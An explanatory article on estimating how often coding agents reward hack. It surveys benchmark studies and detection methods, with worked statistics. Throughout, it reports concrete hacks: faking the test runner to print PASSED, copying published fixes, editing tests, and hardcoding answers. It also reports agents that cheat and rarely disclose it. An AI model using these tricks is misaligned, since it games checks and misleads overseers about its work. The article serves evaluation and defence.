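# Estimating true reward hacking rates when only some tasks have trustworthy ground truth

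## What does a coding agent's pass rate mix together?

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps to complete a software task. The model only generates text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, executes the commands the model writes and feeds back the output, repeating this until the model stops issuing commands. Companies and independent evaluators compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of automatically scored tasks, and developers train agents on the same kind of task. The usual headline figure is the pass rate, the share of runs that pass a task's automated tests.

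Coding agents sometimes pass their tests without doing the intended work. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by strengthening whatever behaviour earned a high score. A pass rate counts these runs together with the honest ones, so it can overstate an agent's ability, and the score alone doesn't show by how much. Evaluators have a trustworthy check for some tasks, but for the rest they have only the test result and perhaps the output of a detector, an automated method (often a second language model reading the transcript) that flags suspected hacks. Any estimate of how often agents hack, or of how often they would have succeeded legitimately, has to start from this mixed data.

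### How the scoring works

Most coding tasks come from bugs that were reported and fixed in public software. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how these tasks are usually built. The benchmark's builders rewind the project's repository (its code and the record of past changes) to a point before the fix, then give it to the agent with the bug report. They hold back a set of tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. When the agent finishes, a script runs these hidden tests on the repository as the agent left it. The tests and the script together make up the official check.

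The check is only a proxy for what the builders want, which is a correct fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a perfect task as one in which every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. The team reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, and had to repair or discard 480. Many of the defects could make a correct solution fail. In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests required something the instruction never mentioned. Other defects could let an incorrect solution pass. For example, one task asked for a new cache but tested only the error cases, so a cache that stored nothing and always reported failure would have passed.

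A reward hack passes the official check in a way that the task's designers did not intend or permit. The simplest kind is looking up the answer. An agent with internet access can download the bug's published fix, and an agent without it may find the fix in the repository's history if the benchmark's builders forgot to delete the later commits. An agent can also tamper with the scoring. Dan and colleagues wrote a scripted agent that changed no source files and replaced the Python interpreter with a small script that printed the word PASSED. It got full marks under the benchmark's original set-up. An agent can also fit its code to the tests it has seen. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of memorised test inputs.

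An agent can do all of this without breaking a written rule or understanding that it is doing anything wrong. NIST, the US standards agency, which also evaluates AI models, defines cheating in evaluations by the evaluator's intent, not the model's. That seems the right choice for measurement. If the evaluator wanted to know whether an agent can repair a memory leak and the agent downloaded the repair, the run provides no evidence of whether it can, even if the instructions didn't forbid the download.

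### Wrong work and forbidden routes

The lookup-table compiler and the downloaded fix are different kinds of hack. The compiler is a hack by outcome, because it passes the check but fails on programs outside its table. The downloaded fix is a hack by conduct, meaning that the agent took a forbidden route. The code itself may be perfectly good, since it is the maintainers' own fix. More hidden tests will eventually catch the compiler, but they will never catch the copied fix because its code has no fault for them to detect.

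Studies that measure hacks by outcome compare pass rates on one set of tests with pass rates on a better one. Zhao and colleagues give agents a visible suite that tests each feature of a program separately, then score the result on held-out tests that combine the same features. They treat the difference in pass rates as the amount of reward hacking. With this method, nobody has to judge the agent's intent, but it also counts many failures that few people would call hacking. An agent that builds each part of a database in good faith but fails to make the parts work together shows the same gap as one that set out to game the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models, as one would expect if much of the gap were ordinary lack of skill.

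Definitions based on conduct, by contrast, classify a run by what the agent did. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, counts a run as a hack if the agent hardcodes an answer or edits the test files, even when an independent check finds the submitted solution correct. Such cases occur because the tasks in Gomez's experiment had faulty tests that could reject valid solutions, and an agent with a working program might edit the tests to make it pass. An outcome definition would not count that run as a hack.

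A pass can also be unearned without involving a violation. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, when the task's grading criteria required an existing one. The checker missed the error, and the run passed. The paper calls this an unearned pass because the work did not meet the requirements. It does not call it a violation, a label it keeps for runs with evidence of a concrete bypass, of intent, and of relevance to the grade.

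Defining hacking by conduct requires rules about which routes to a solution are forbidden, and researchers differ on those rules. Suppose a model remembers the published fix from its training data and types it out. Gui counts that as honest work because the knowledge was already in the model when the run began. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a shortcut. The two could agree on what happened in every transcript and still report different hacking rates, so a rate based on conduct means little unless the reader knows the rules behind it.

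### Six rates and a worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent once on each of 1,000 tasks and defines hacks by the agent's conduct. Of the tasks, 800 are hackable, meaning a reward hack can pass the official check. The other 200 are unhackable, meaning the evaluator has strengthened the check until no known hack can pass it, and so trusts a pass. The agent passes 560 of the hackable tasks and uses a hack in 140 of those passing runs. It passes 118 of the unhackable tasks.

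| Rate | Definition | On the 800 hackable tasks | Can the evaluator see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | Share of all runs that pass the official check, by any route | 560 / 800 = 70% | Yes |
| Hacked share | Share of passing runs in which the agent used a hack | 140 / 560 = 25% | No |
| Hack attempt rate | Share of all runs in which the agent tried a hack, whether or not it worked | At least 140 / 800 = 17.5% | No |
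| Honest pass rate | Share of all runs that pass without a hack while the loophole is open | 420 / 800 = 52.5% | No |
| Loophole-free solve rate | Share of runs that would solve the task if no hack were available | Depends on what the hacking runs would have done | No |
| Score inflation | Pass rate minus loophole-free solve rate, on the same tasks | Depends on the row above | No |

Hacks make up 25% of the passes but 17.5% of the runs, so a report that an agent "hacked 25% of the time" could refer to either passes or runs. The honest pass rate can be calculated from the first two rows as the pass rate times one minus the hacked share, or 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525.

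Attempts need their own row because an agent can try shortcuts often and almost never succeed. Ludwig and colleagues had a panel of three language models read transcripts and record separately whether the agent tried a shortcut, whether the shortcut worked, and whether the task then passed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks, the panel found that the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried a shortcut in 73.5% of runs with the network off, but recorded no shortcut that worked. On SWE-bench Multilingual, with the network on, the same model tried a shortcut in 90.1% of runs, and 72.1% of all runs both passed and used a shortcut that had worked. Since 89.6% of runs passed, the hacked share of passes was about 80% and the honest pass rate was 17.5%. These figures depend on the panel's judgments, which may contain errors. The attempt rate is relevant to concerns about the agent's dispositions,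 and it is alarming on both benchmarks. The failed attempts on DeepSWE added no passes, so they did not inflate the score.

### Would the agent have solved the task anyway?

A hacked pass doesn't show that the agent would have failed without the hack. An agent that finds the fix online in its first minute has never tried to write one, and the transcript gives little idea of what it would have produced. The honest pass rate measures how often the agent passes without hacking while the loophole is open. It can therefore differ from the loophole-free solve rate, which is how often the agent would pass if the loophole were closed and can't be observed in the same run.

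There is good evidence that a coding agent can pass tasks it could not solve without copying. Before Dan and colleagues cut off network access, a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. So the model could solve roughly two thirds of these tasks without copying and apparently could not solve the rest, though some results will change between runs by chance.

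Luo and colleagues compared runs on individual tasks before and after closing the loopholes. In a task from the automation tool Ansible, Claude Opus 4.7 had read the official fix in the repository's history. After they removed the fix from the history, new runs by the same model passed legitimately. Another task asked for a description of an industrial robot's links and joints, and three models had each retrieved a published one. Without network access, those models passed only one of nine new attempts in total. The original scores did not distinguish the two tasks. Across a whole benchmark, Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found that one model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes, yet its score fell by only 14.1 points when the loopholes were closed.

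In the worked example everything turns on the 140 hacked runs. Let *s* be the share of them in which the agent would have solved the task honestly had there been no hack to use. If closing the loophole changes nothing in the other 660 runs, then

loophole-free solve rate = 52.5% + 17.5% × *s*

score inflation = 17.5% × (1 − *s*)

If *s* is zero, inflation is the full 17.5 points. If *s* is one half, inflation is 8.75 points and the loophole-free solve rate is 61.25%. If *s* is one, there is no inflation, and the 70% pass rate accurately measures the agent's ability even though a quarter of the passes came from hacks.

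The assumption about the other 660 runs could be wrong in either direction. In some of the 240 failed runs, the agent may have spent its time on a hack that did not work and would otherwise have solved the task, which would raise the loophole-free rate. Closing a loophole can also remove legitimate help, which would lower the rate. For example, cutting off internet access prevents an agent from reading documentation as well as from downloading a fix. So 52.5% and 70% are reasonable but not quite strict limits for the loophole-free rate.

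The choice of rate can matter a great deal. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated a "time horizon" for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) when every cheating attempt counted as a failure, and more than 270 hours when the same attempts counted as successes. The low figure resembles an honest pass rate and the high one a plain pass rate. Neither is a loophole-free estimate, because the low figure assumes that the model would have failed every task on which it cheated, and the high one assumes that it would have solved every task on which its cheating succeeded.

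### What the evaluator has to work with

In the example, the evaluator knows which 800 tasks are hackable, which 200 are not, and whether each run passed. There were 560 passes on the hackable tasks and 118 on the others, for a total of 678 and an overall pass rate of 67.8%. The evaluator also has transcripts, but reading them takes time. The evaluator doesn't know that 140 of the 560 passes were hacked and 420 were honest, how many hacking attempts there were, or the value of *s*.

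A pass on an unhackable task is trustworthy, so the 59% pass rate on those tasks reflects real solutions. The 11-point gap between 59% and 70% measures score inflation only if the two groups of tasks are alike in every respect that affects how often the agent solves them, and the example gives no reason to think they are.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that test results alone cannot reveal the hacks, however many results there are and however closely they are studied.

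### Why test results alone cannot reveal the hacks

In their training setting, a model responds to prompts, a verifier (the counterpart of the official check) accepts or rejects each response, and training makes accepted responses more likely. *R* is 1 when the verifier accepts a response and 0 when it rejects it. *c* is 1 when the response is truly correct and 0 when it is not. A hack is defined by its outcome, as any response with *R* = 1 and *c* = 0.

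Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier stays fixed and never rejects correct work, so every rejected response is wrong and *c* can't exceed *R*. Any labelling of the accepted responses as correct or incorrect is compatible with the verifier's behaviour. They also let the evaluator record every prompt, response and verdict, and even the model's internal parameters at each step, but the evaluator gets no feedback on correctness from outside the verifier.

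Proposition 4.1 concerns detecting whether there are any hacks at all. Imagine two worlds with the same prompts, verifier, starting model and random draws. Every accepted response is correct in the first world, but some are hacks in the second. When training starts, the model gets the same first prompt in both worlds and gives the same response. The verifier returns the same verdict, because the verdict doesn't depend on correctness, so the model receives the same update. Every later step matches for the same reason, so the two training records are identical. A monitor that works only from the record must therefore raise an alarm in both worlds, which is a false alarm in the first, or in neither, which misses the hacks in the second. If the monitor is randomized, its detection rate in the second world exactly equals its false alarm rate in the first.

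Proposition 4.2 covers the case where the evaluator already knows that some passes are hacks and wants to find out which ones. Suppose a labelling of the accepted responses contains both correct work and hacks. Swapping the two labels throughout gives another labelling that also contains hacks and also fits the record. For any accepted response, the monitor gives the same verdict under both labellings, and that verdict is right under exactly one of them. Its two probabilities of error therefore add up to one, so at least one of them is a half or more, and in the worst case the monitor does no better than guessing at random.

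The argument also applies to an evaluation, which is the same process without the training updates. It applies to hacks by conduct too when the evaluator has only a column of passes and fails, since the tests return a pass whether the agent wrote the fix or copied it. In the worked example, the column is the same whether 140 or 420 of the 560 passes are hacks, but the honest pass rate is 52.5% in the first case and 17.5% in the second. The column is consistent with any honest pass rate from zero to 70%.

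Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to show how much acceptance and correctness can differ. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. By the end of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Because they designed the task to be hackable, this gap doesn't indicate how large the gap is on real benchmarks. But an evaluator who watched only the acceptance rate would have thought the model was steadily improving.

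The assumption that the verifier never rejects correct work looks unrealistic, given how many SWE-Bench Pro tasks had tests that did so, but the impossibility holds without it. Moya and colleagues point out that allowing false rejections leaves even more labellings open, and the indistinguishable pairs are still among them. The assumption that the verifier is fixed matters more. If an evaluator writes stronger tests partway through, those tests add information about correctness, and the two worlds may no longer match.

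The theorem relies most heavily on the assumption that correctness could be anything the verifier permits. The record contains every response in full, so the theorem covers even a monitor that reads every line of code. Yet a programmer who opens the "compiler" and finds 2,900 lines of memorised answers knows that it is a hack. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the programmer knows what a compiler is for, and that knowledge rules out every labelling on which the lookup table counts as correct. Moya and colleagues explicitly deny only that a monitor is guaranteed to work across all compatible labellings; they do not claim that every monitor fails on every task. Hacks by conduct are often even easier to spot, since the command that fetched the published fix may be in the transcript and the evaluator knows the rule against it. Such knowledge is why detectors can work at all, but measuring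 how well a given detector works requires some runs for which the truth is known.

Audits supply those runs. In the theorem's terms, an audit reveals the true value of *c* for one accepted response and rules out every labelling that disagrees with it. A single confirmed hack rules out the possibility that there are none, which no number of further test results could do. Logically, though, each audit settles only one run. If the evaluator in the example audits ten of the 560 passes and finds three hacks, the total could still be anywhere from 3 to 553. If the evaluator chose the ten at random, the three hacks are also evidence about the 550 unaudited passes, which narrows the plausible range.

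## Which tasks have ground truth that can be trusted?

An audit settles a run only if the auditor can tell whether the agent hacked. A trusted label is a verdict on one run that comes from a strong check or careful human review and that the evaluator treats as true. Researchers get such labels by holding back some of the tests, strengthening the official check, setting tasks that nobody can pass honestly, planting loopholes and logging their use, or having people read the runs. All of these methods sometimes give wrong labels, and one that catches nearly every hack of one kind may miss another kind completely.

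### Held-out tests

The simplest method is to show the agent some of the tests and hold back the rest. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) did this in *EvilGenie* with 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions. For each problem, they removed a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. The agent then had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, the remaining test cases and a script to run them, all of which it could edit.

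Gabor and colleagues flagged any run that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test, because code that solves the problem should pass both sets and code that merely repeats the visible answers should fail the hidden ones. They also logged edits to the test files and had language models judge the finished code. A person then reviewed the 27 cases these methods singled out.

Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning that the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The other 145 were clear. Three commercial agents, running 2025 models, gave these results:

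| Agent | Honest and correct (145 clear problems) | Hardcoded answers (145 clear) | Heuristic solution (145 clear) | Hardcoded answers (9 ambiguous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | 77.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | 42.1% | 2.1% | 20.7% | 33.3% |
| Google's Gemini CLI | 58.6% | 0% | 0% | 22.2% |

Codex hardcoded answers on 1 of 145 clear problems and 4 of 9 ambiguous ones. Nine problems are too few to estimate the second rate precisely (95% interval: about 19% to 73%), but the difference is much too large to be chance. On some of the ambiguous problems, the expected output was an arbitrary choice, so an honest program had almost no chance of passing. The same agent will probably hack more on a benchmark with more faulty tests.

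The hidden tests were a poor guide to which runs were hacks. On the clear problems, nine runs by the three agents passed all the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Four were honest programs that ran too slowly or missed an edge case, and each failed only one hidden test. Two were reward hacks. The other three were heuristics, which work on many inputs without solving the general problem, for example by searching small cases properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones. Gabor and colleagues count heuristics as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, although an outcome definition would count any that passed as reward hacks.

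Some hacks were also missed. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones, because LiveCodeBench's test cases were poorly spread over the possible inputs. Gemini CLI once rewrote the test script and then submitted a correct solution. The reviewers classed this as a hack because of Gemini CLI's conduct, which no test of the code could expose. At least two of Claude Code's three hardcoded solutions on clear problems failed even the visible tests, so an evaluator estimating the hack attempt rate would miss such runs by looking only at passing ones. Since people read few of the unflagged runs, the hacking rates in the table are minimums.

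Zhao and colleagues wrote an average of 59 visible and 93 hidden tests for each of the 30 large programming tasks in SpecBench. The hidden tests check features in combination. They cover only behavior that the specification requires, and a reference program passes both sets. The lookup-table "compiler" scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. A SQL database whose parts did not work together scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones, although the agent had not cheated. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the generated programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common.

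When the agents could see some combined tests, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once. So a failed hidden test proves that the code is wrong, provided the test is fair, but not that the agent gamed the visible tests. A pass proves only that the code handles the inputs tested.

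### Strengthened checks

An evaluator can also try to close the loopholes so that only honest solutions pass. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, first measured how many tasks needed this. They gave three frontier models 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told them to pass the official check without solving the task. The models could not read the check's code. A language model then discarded passes that looked like honest solutions, and the researchers confirmed its verdicts by hand on the first 49 hackable tasks. At least one hack succeeded on 323 tasks (16%).

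Many of these tasks could be hacked in several ways. One task required a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions, and the check ran a standard program that lists them. One hack replaced that program with a script that printed the three resolutions. Another installed empty packages under the required names, and a third started a dummy process with the display server's name. Patching the check against any one of these hacks does not stop the other two.

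The repair therefore runs as a loop with three language-model agents: a hacker, a fixer and a solver. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the check without doing the work. If an attempt succeeds, the fixer edits the check to block it. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the edit is kept only if the solver passes the edited check. The loop ends when the hacker fails all three attempts or after ten rounds. During the loop, the hacker can read the check's source code, which helps a weak model find exploits that a stronger model without the code would find only by luck. Each fix applies to all tasks that use the same scoring code.

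Zhong, Segal and colleagues ran the loop with a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, and then had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro attack the results. On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors and all tasks share one check, the attacker's success rate fell from 76% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks that each have their own check, the rate fell only from 39% to 17% of attempts. At least one of three attempts still succeeded on 30% of the 77 hardened tasks. (A judge classed about a tenth of the successful attacks as honest solutions, so the true figures are a little lower.) The small model had never found some of the surviving exploits. Others are exploits that no check can catch. For example, one task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the benchmark's container the result looks exactly like an ordinary deletion.

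The label "unhackable" is therefore provisional, because it means only that a particular attacker, with particular access and a limited number of tries, found no hack. The audit above found 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0 hackable. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 47 hackable tasks among the same 89, and 409 among 1,860 tasks across five benchmarks. Both papers report the same total of 3,632 hacking runs, so some of the increase may come from how they counted tasks.

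Zeng and colleagues improved the loop by moving the check into a separate sandbox, out of the agent's reach, and transferring only the agent's finished output. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5's success rate when told to hack fell from 70% of attempts to 12%. When the same model could read the check, it still succeeded in 63% of attempts, down from 99%. Across all their benchmarks, Opus 5 could initially hack 295 tasks. After hardening, it failed all three attempts on 201 of them. Three failures are weak evidence that a task is secure, because an attacker who finds an exploit in 30% of attempts will miss it in all three about a third of the time.

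These rates describe agents told to hack, and an agent doing its ordinary work may never look for the loopholes those agents found. To estimate the ordinary agent's loophole-free solve rate, an evaluator only needs a check that stops the hacks that agent would actually use. The next model may use different hacks, so the same check may not work for it.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that better tests still accept copied fixes. To trust a pass, an evaluator also has to remove the fix from the environment and cut off network access.

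An easier precaution for checks that nobody has hardened is to try them on work of known quality. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trusted an official check only if it accepted the reference solution, rejected some bad candidates and gave the same verdicts in three repeated runs. They also deleted parts of the check to see whether any candidate would reveal the gap, and settled contradictory verdicts by hand. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that people had screened for quality, the candidates were the reference fix, an empty patch and the reference fix with one line missing. These test a check against incomplete work, but none of them is a hack, so a check can pass and still be easy to cheat. Human screening also misses faults. Zhang and colleagues note that 26 of the 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong patches a year after 93 developers had screened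 the pool they came from.

### Tests that reject valid work

A stronger check can reject honest work along with hacks. After hardening, honest attempts on Terminal Bench passed 65.2% of the time, down from 76.1%. In one task, the fixer added a test that compared intermediate results with those of a reference solution. The test stopped agents from faking success but also rejected legitimate variations on the method. On KernelBench, Zhong, Segal and colleagues saved money by replacing the solver with a stored reference solution. That solution never used the standard function for loading custom graphics code, so it kept working when the fixer's defences disabled that function. The final check rejected every honest attempt by the stronger models until the researchers had the fixer relax two of its defences.

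Errors of this kind can badly distort an estimate of inflation. In the worked example, the agent passed 118 of 200 unhackable tasks, or 59%, against 70% of the hackable ones. On Terminal Bench, hardening eliminated about one in seven honest passes. If it had the same effect here, the agent would really have solved about 138 of the 200 tasks, or 69%, and the gap would shrink from 11 points to one. One in seven may be too high, since some of the lost passes could have been wrong solutions that the stronger check correctly rejected.

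Many ordinary benchmark tests have the same fault without any hardening, because their authors wrote them to confirm one particular fix. In one task from the web framework Django, the bug report is about a date field that crashes when someone enters an enormous year, but the test requires the field to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which isn't in the report. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) calls such tests overspecified and uses two language models to look for them. Each model read the task description and the tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task was flagged only if both judged that some reasonable correct fix would fail.

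On 206 tasks of known status, most of them settled by earlier human reviews, the pair caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified (117 of 500 tasks) and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The Pro figure is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could not measure how often they flagged sound tasks by mistake. The 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved, on average, 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

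A low solve rate might only mean that the flagged tasks are hard. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged requirements, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed on those tasks, and 61% passed. But weaker tests also let more bad patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and in the cases they inspected, most of these patches had left part of the problem unfixed. Overspecification therefore seems to explain much of the 61%, but not all. Aggarwal and Hu treat the gain from regrading, 33 to 60 tasks per submission, as an upper bound.

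An overspecified test records honest solutions as failures. It also gives the agent a reason to cheat, as the ambiguous EvilGenie problems did. Even a pass is a little suspect, because the agent must have guessed a detail the task didn't state, inferred it from the surrounding code or remembered it from training.

### Impossible tasks

A faulty test can provide trustworthy ground truth if the evaluator knows exactly where the fault is. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used a language model to rewrite tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that they contradicted the task descriptions. A "one-off" change alters a single expected value, for example from 2 to 3. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds a second one that expects a different result for the same input. Agents were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report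 any test that was wrong. An agent that passes has therefore almost certainly broken these instructions, either by altering the tests or by writing code to fit the faulty ones.

For SWE-bench, the researchers kept a changed test only if both the original fix and the unrepaired code failed it. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do the same for LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for it.

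GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, its pass rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest one. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving it the option to stop and flag the problem for a human cut the rate from 54% to 9%. The newer GPT-5.6 still cheated in 86% of 120 runs in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a preregistered study of impossible coding tasks.

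False alarms are rare here. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini hid the tests from the agents, the pass rate fell almost to zero, and most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from code flexible enough to satisfy tests the agent had not anticipated. *ImpossibleBench* also describes a case that is harder to classify. An agent fixed a real bug, then met a test that required Python to treat one class as two different objects. It reversed the test and admitted this in its summary. The run counts as a hack because the agent disobeyed an explicit instruction, but many programmers would want a colleague to do the same. Most cheating is less open. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, the agent clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of 264 cheating runs.

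Impossible tasks are well suited to testing detectors because their labels are so clean. In *ImpossibleBench*, language-model monitors missed many of the hacks on the SWE-bench version. Impossible tasks are much less useful for estimating how often an agent hacks on normal work. Every pass is a hack by construction, whichever agent is tested, and the results don't measure what the agent can do honestly. An agent that cheats whenever cheating is the only way to pass may seldom cheat on tasks it can solve. Impossible tasks also don't catch agents that copy the published fix, because that fix fails the altered test.

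### Planted loopholes

Hacks on solvable tasks are easier to label if the evaluator has planted the loophole. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), each of 89 Terminal Bench tasks contains an extra folder called "admin" that holds the reference solution and the tests. A monitoring program logs every read or write of these files, so nobody has to interpret the transcript. Five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs. The table shows the share of completed runs in which the agent read or wrote to the planted files, for three of the five sets of instructions.

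| Model | No warning | General warning not to exploit a vulnerability | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

These are close to hack attempt rates, since they include runs that went on to fail. A log entry proves that the agent opened the file, but not that it cheated. The note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid opening them, so the high rates in the "no warning" column include agents that broke no stated rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 found the full solution in a test file, used it, told the user and offered to redo the work without it. Logging rules can also flag ordinary engineering. Gui found that one rule flagged every model on a task about a failing build,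 where inspecting the system's configuration was part of the job.

Missed hacks are the larger problem. If an agent passes by faking a program's output and never opens the planted folder, the log records no hack. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni chose a version of Terminal Bench in which the maintainers had revised 28 tasks, hoping that fewer loopholes remained, and they describe their rates as a lower bound. The rates are a lower bound for the modified tasks if every logged access is a hack. They may not be one for the original benchmark, which has no planted folder of answers and so gives an agent fewer chances to cheat.

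The measured rate also depends heavily on what the evaluator plants. In the text games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution file but exploited a planted bug in the game's code in 28% of its trials. Rates differ even more between benchmarks. When Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four of their models on the two older benchmarks, all four hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench and at most 2% in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four with the planted folder and least often on the impossible tasks. Each benchmark had fairly good labels for the behaviour it was built to catch, so the rates differ mostly because the benchmarks were built to catch different behaviours.

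Even with a perfect log, we would not know how often the model would solve the tasks if there were no loophole, especially since half of the first accesses under the general warning came in the first quarter of the run.

### Human review

People can recognise hacks that nobody planned for, and most of the other methods rely on human judgment at some point. But people's judgments are less consistent than "ground truth" suggests. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception between AI agents, two paid raters read each of 53 transcripts and gave the same answer to 68% of the yes-or-no questions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.27. Programmers looking for a deleted test would surely agree more often, but disputes about conduct are common in coding too. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch.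 In a test with internet access, nine language models judged whether the agents cheated, and they disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three stronger agents. A human reviewer would have to settle the same questions.

Careful review takes a lot of time. *OSReward* (2026) labeled the runs of agents that operate ordinary computer programs by having three graduate students judge each run independently and write down their reasons. Experienced researchers resolved the disagreements. The work took about 800 hours.

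To save effort, researchers often review only the runs that an automatic method has already flagged. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) inspected a random 400 of the runs that its rule had labelled as hacks and confirmed every one. This is strong evidence that the rule seldom raises false alarms on runs like these, probably in fewer than 1% of the runs it flags. But it doesn't show how many hacks the rule missed, because the review didn't include unflagged runs. EvilGenie's review has much the same gap, apart from some spot checks.

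The table shows how each source of labels tends to fail. For a strengthened check, a false alarm means rejecting a valid solution.

| Label source | Hacks it covers | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Code fitted to the visible tests | Honest code that is slow, misses an edge case or can't combine features | Heuristics that pass the hidden tests; copied fixes; tampering alongside correct code |
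| Strengthened checks | Exploits found during hardening | Valid solutions that differ from the expected one | Exploits not yet found; copied fixes, unless the evaluator removes their source |
| Impossible tasks | Special-casing and changes to the tests | Unusually flexible code; badly altered tests; open correction of a faulty test | Failed attempts; copied fixes; any hacking on solvable tasks |
| Planted loopholes | Use of the planted files or bugs | Accidental, harmless or openly reported access | Every hack that the evaluator did not plant |
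| Human review | Any hack that leaves traces in the code or transcript | Unusual but legitimate work; conduct on which the rules are unclear | Well-disguised hacks; hacks in runs that nobody read |

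## How is a flawed detector's count turned into a hacking rate?

An evaluator can cheaply run a detector on every transcript, but the detector misses some hacks and flags some honest work. If the evaluator knows how often the detector makes each kind of mistake, a short formula turns the number of flags into an estimate of the number of hacks. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening, where researchers use the number of positive results from a cheap test to estimate how many people have the disease.

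### From flags to hacks

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real hacks that it flags. Its specificity is the share of honest runs that it leaves unflagged. The flagged runs consist of the hacks it caught and the honest runs it flagged by mistake, so

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The true share here is the hacked share. Collecting the terms that contain it gives

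flagged share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share

So an agent that never hacks still has a flagged share of 1 − specificity, and each extra point of hacking adds (sensitivity + specificity − 1) points. Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the evaluator in the worked example runs a detector with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95 on the 560 passes from hackable tasks.

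| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked passes | 112 | 28 | 140 |
| Honest passes | 21 | 399 | 420 |
| All passes | 133 | 427 | 560 |

The evaluator sees only the bottom row, where the flagged share is 133 / 560, or 23.75%. Subtracting the 5% that the detector would flag even without any hacking leaves 18.75%, and dividing that by 0.75 gives 25%, which is correct. This also gives the correct honest pass rate, 52.5%.

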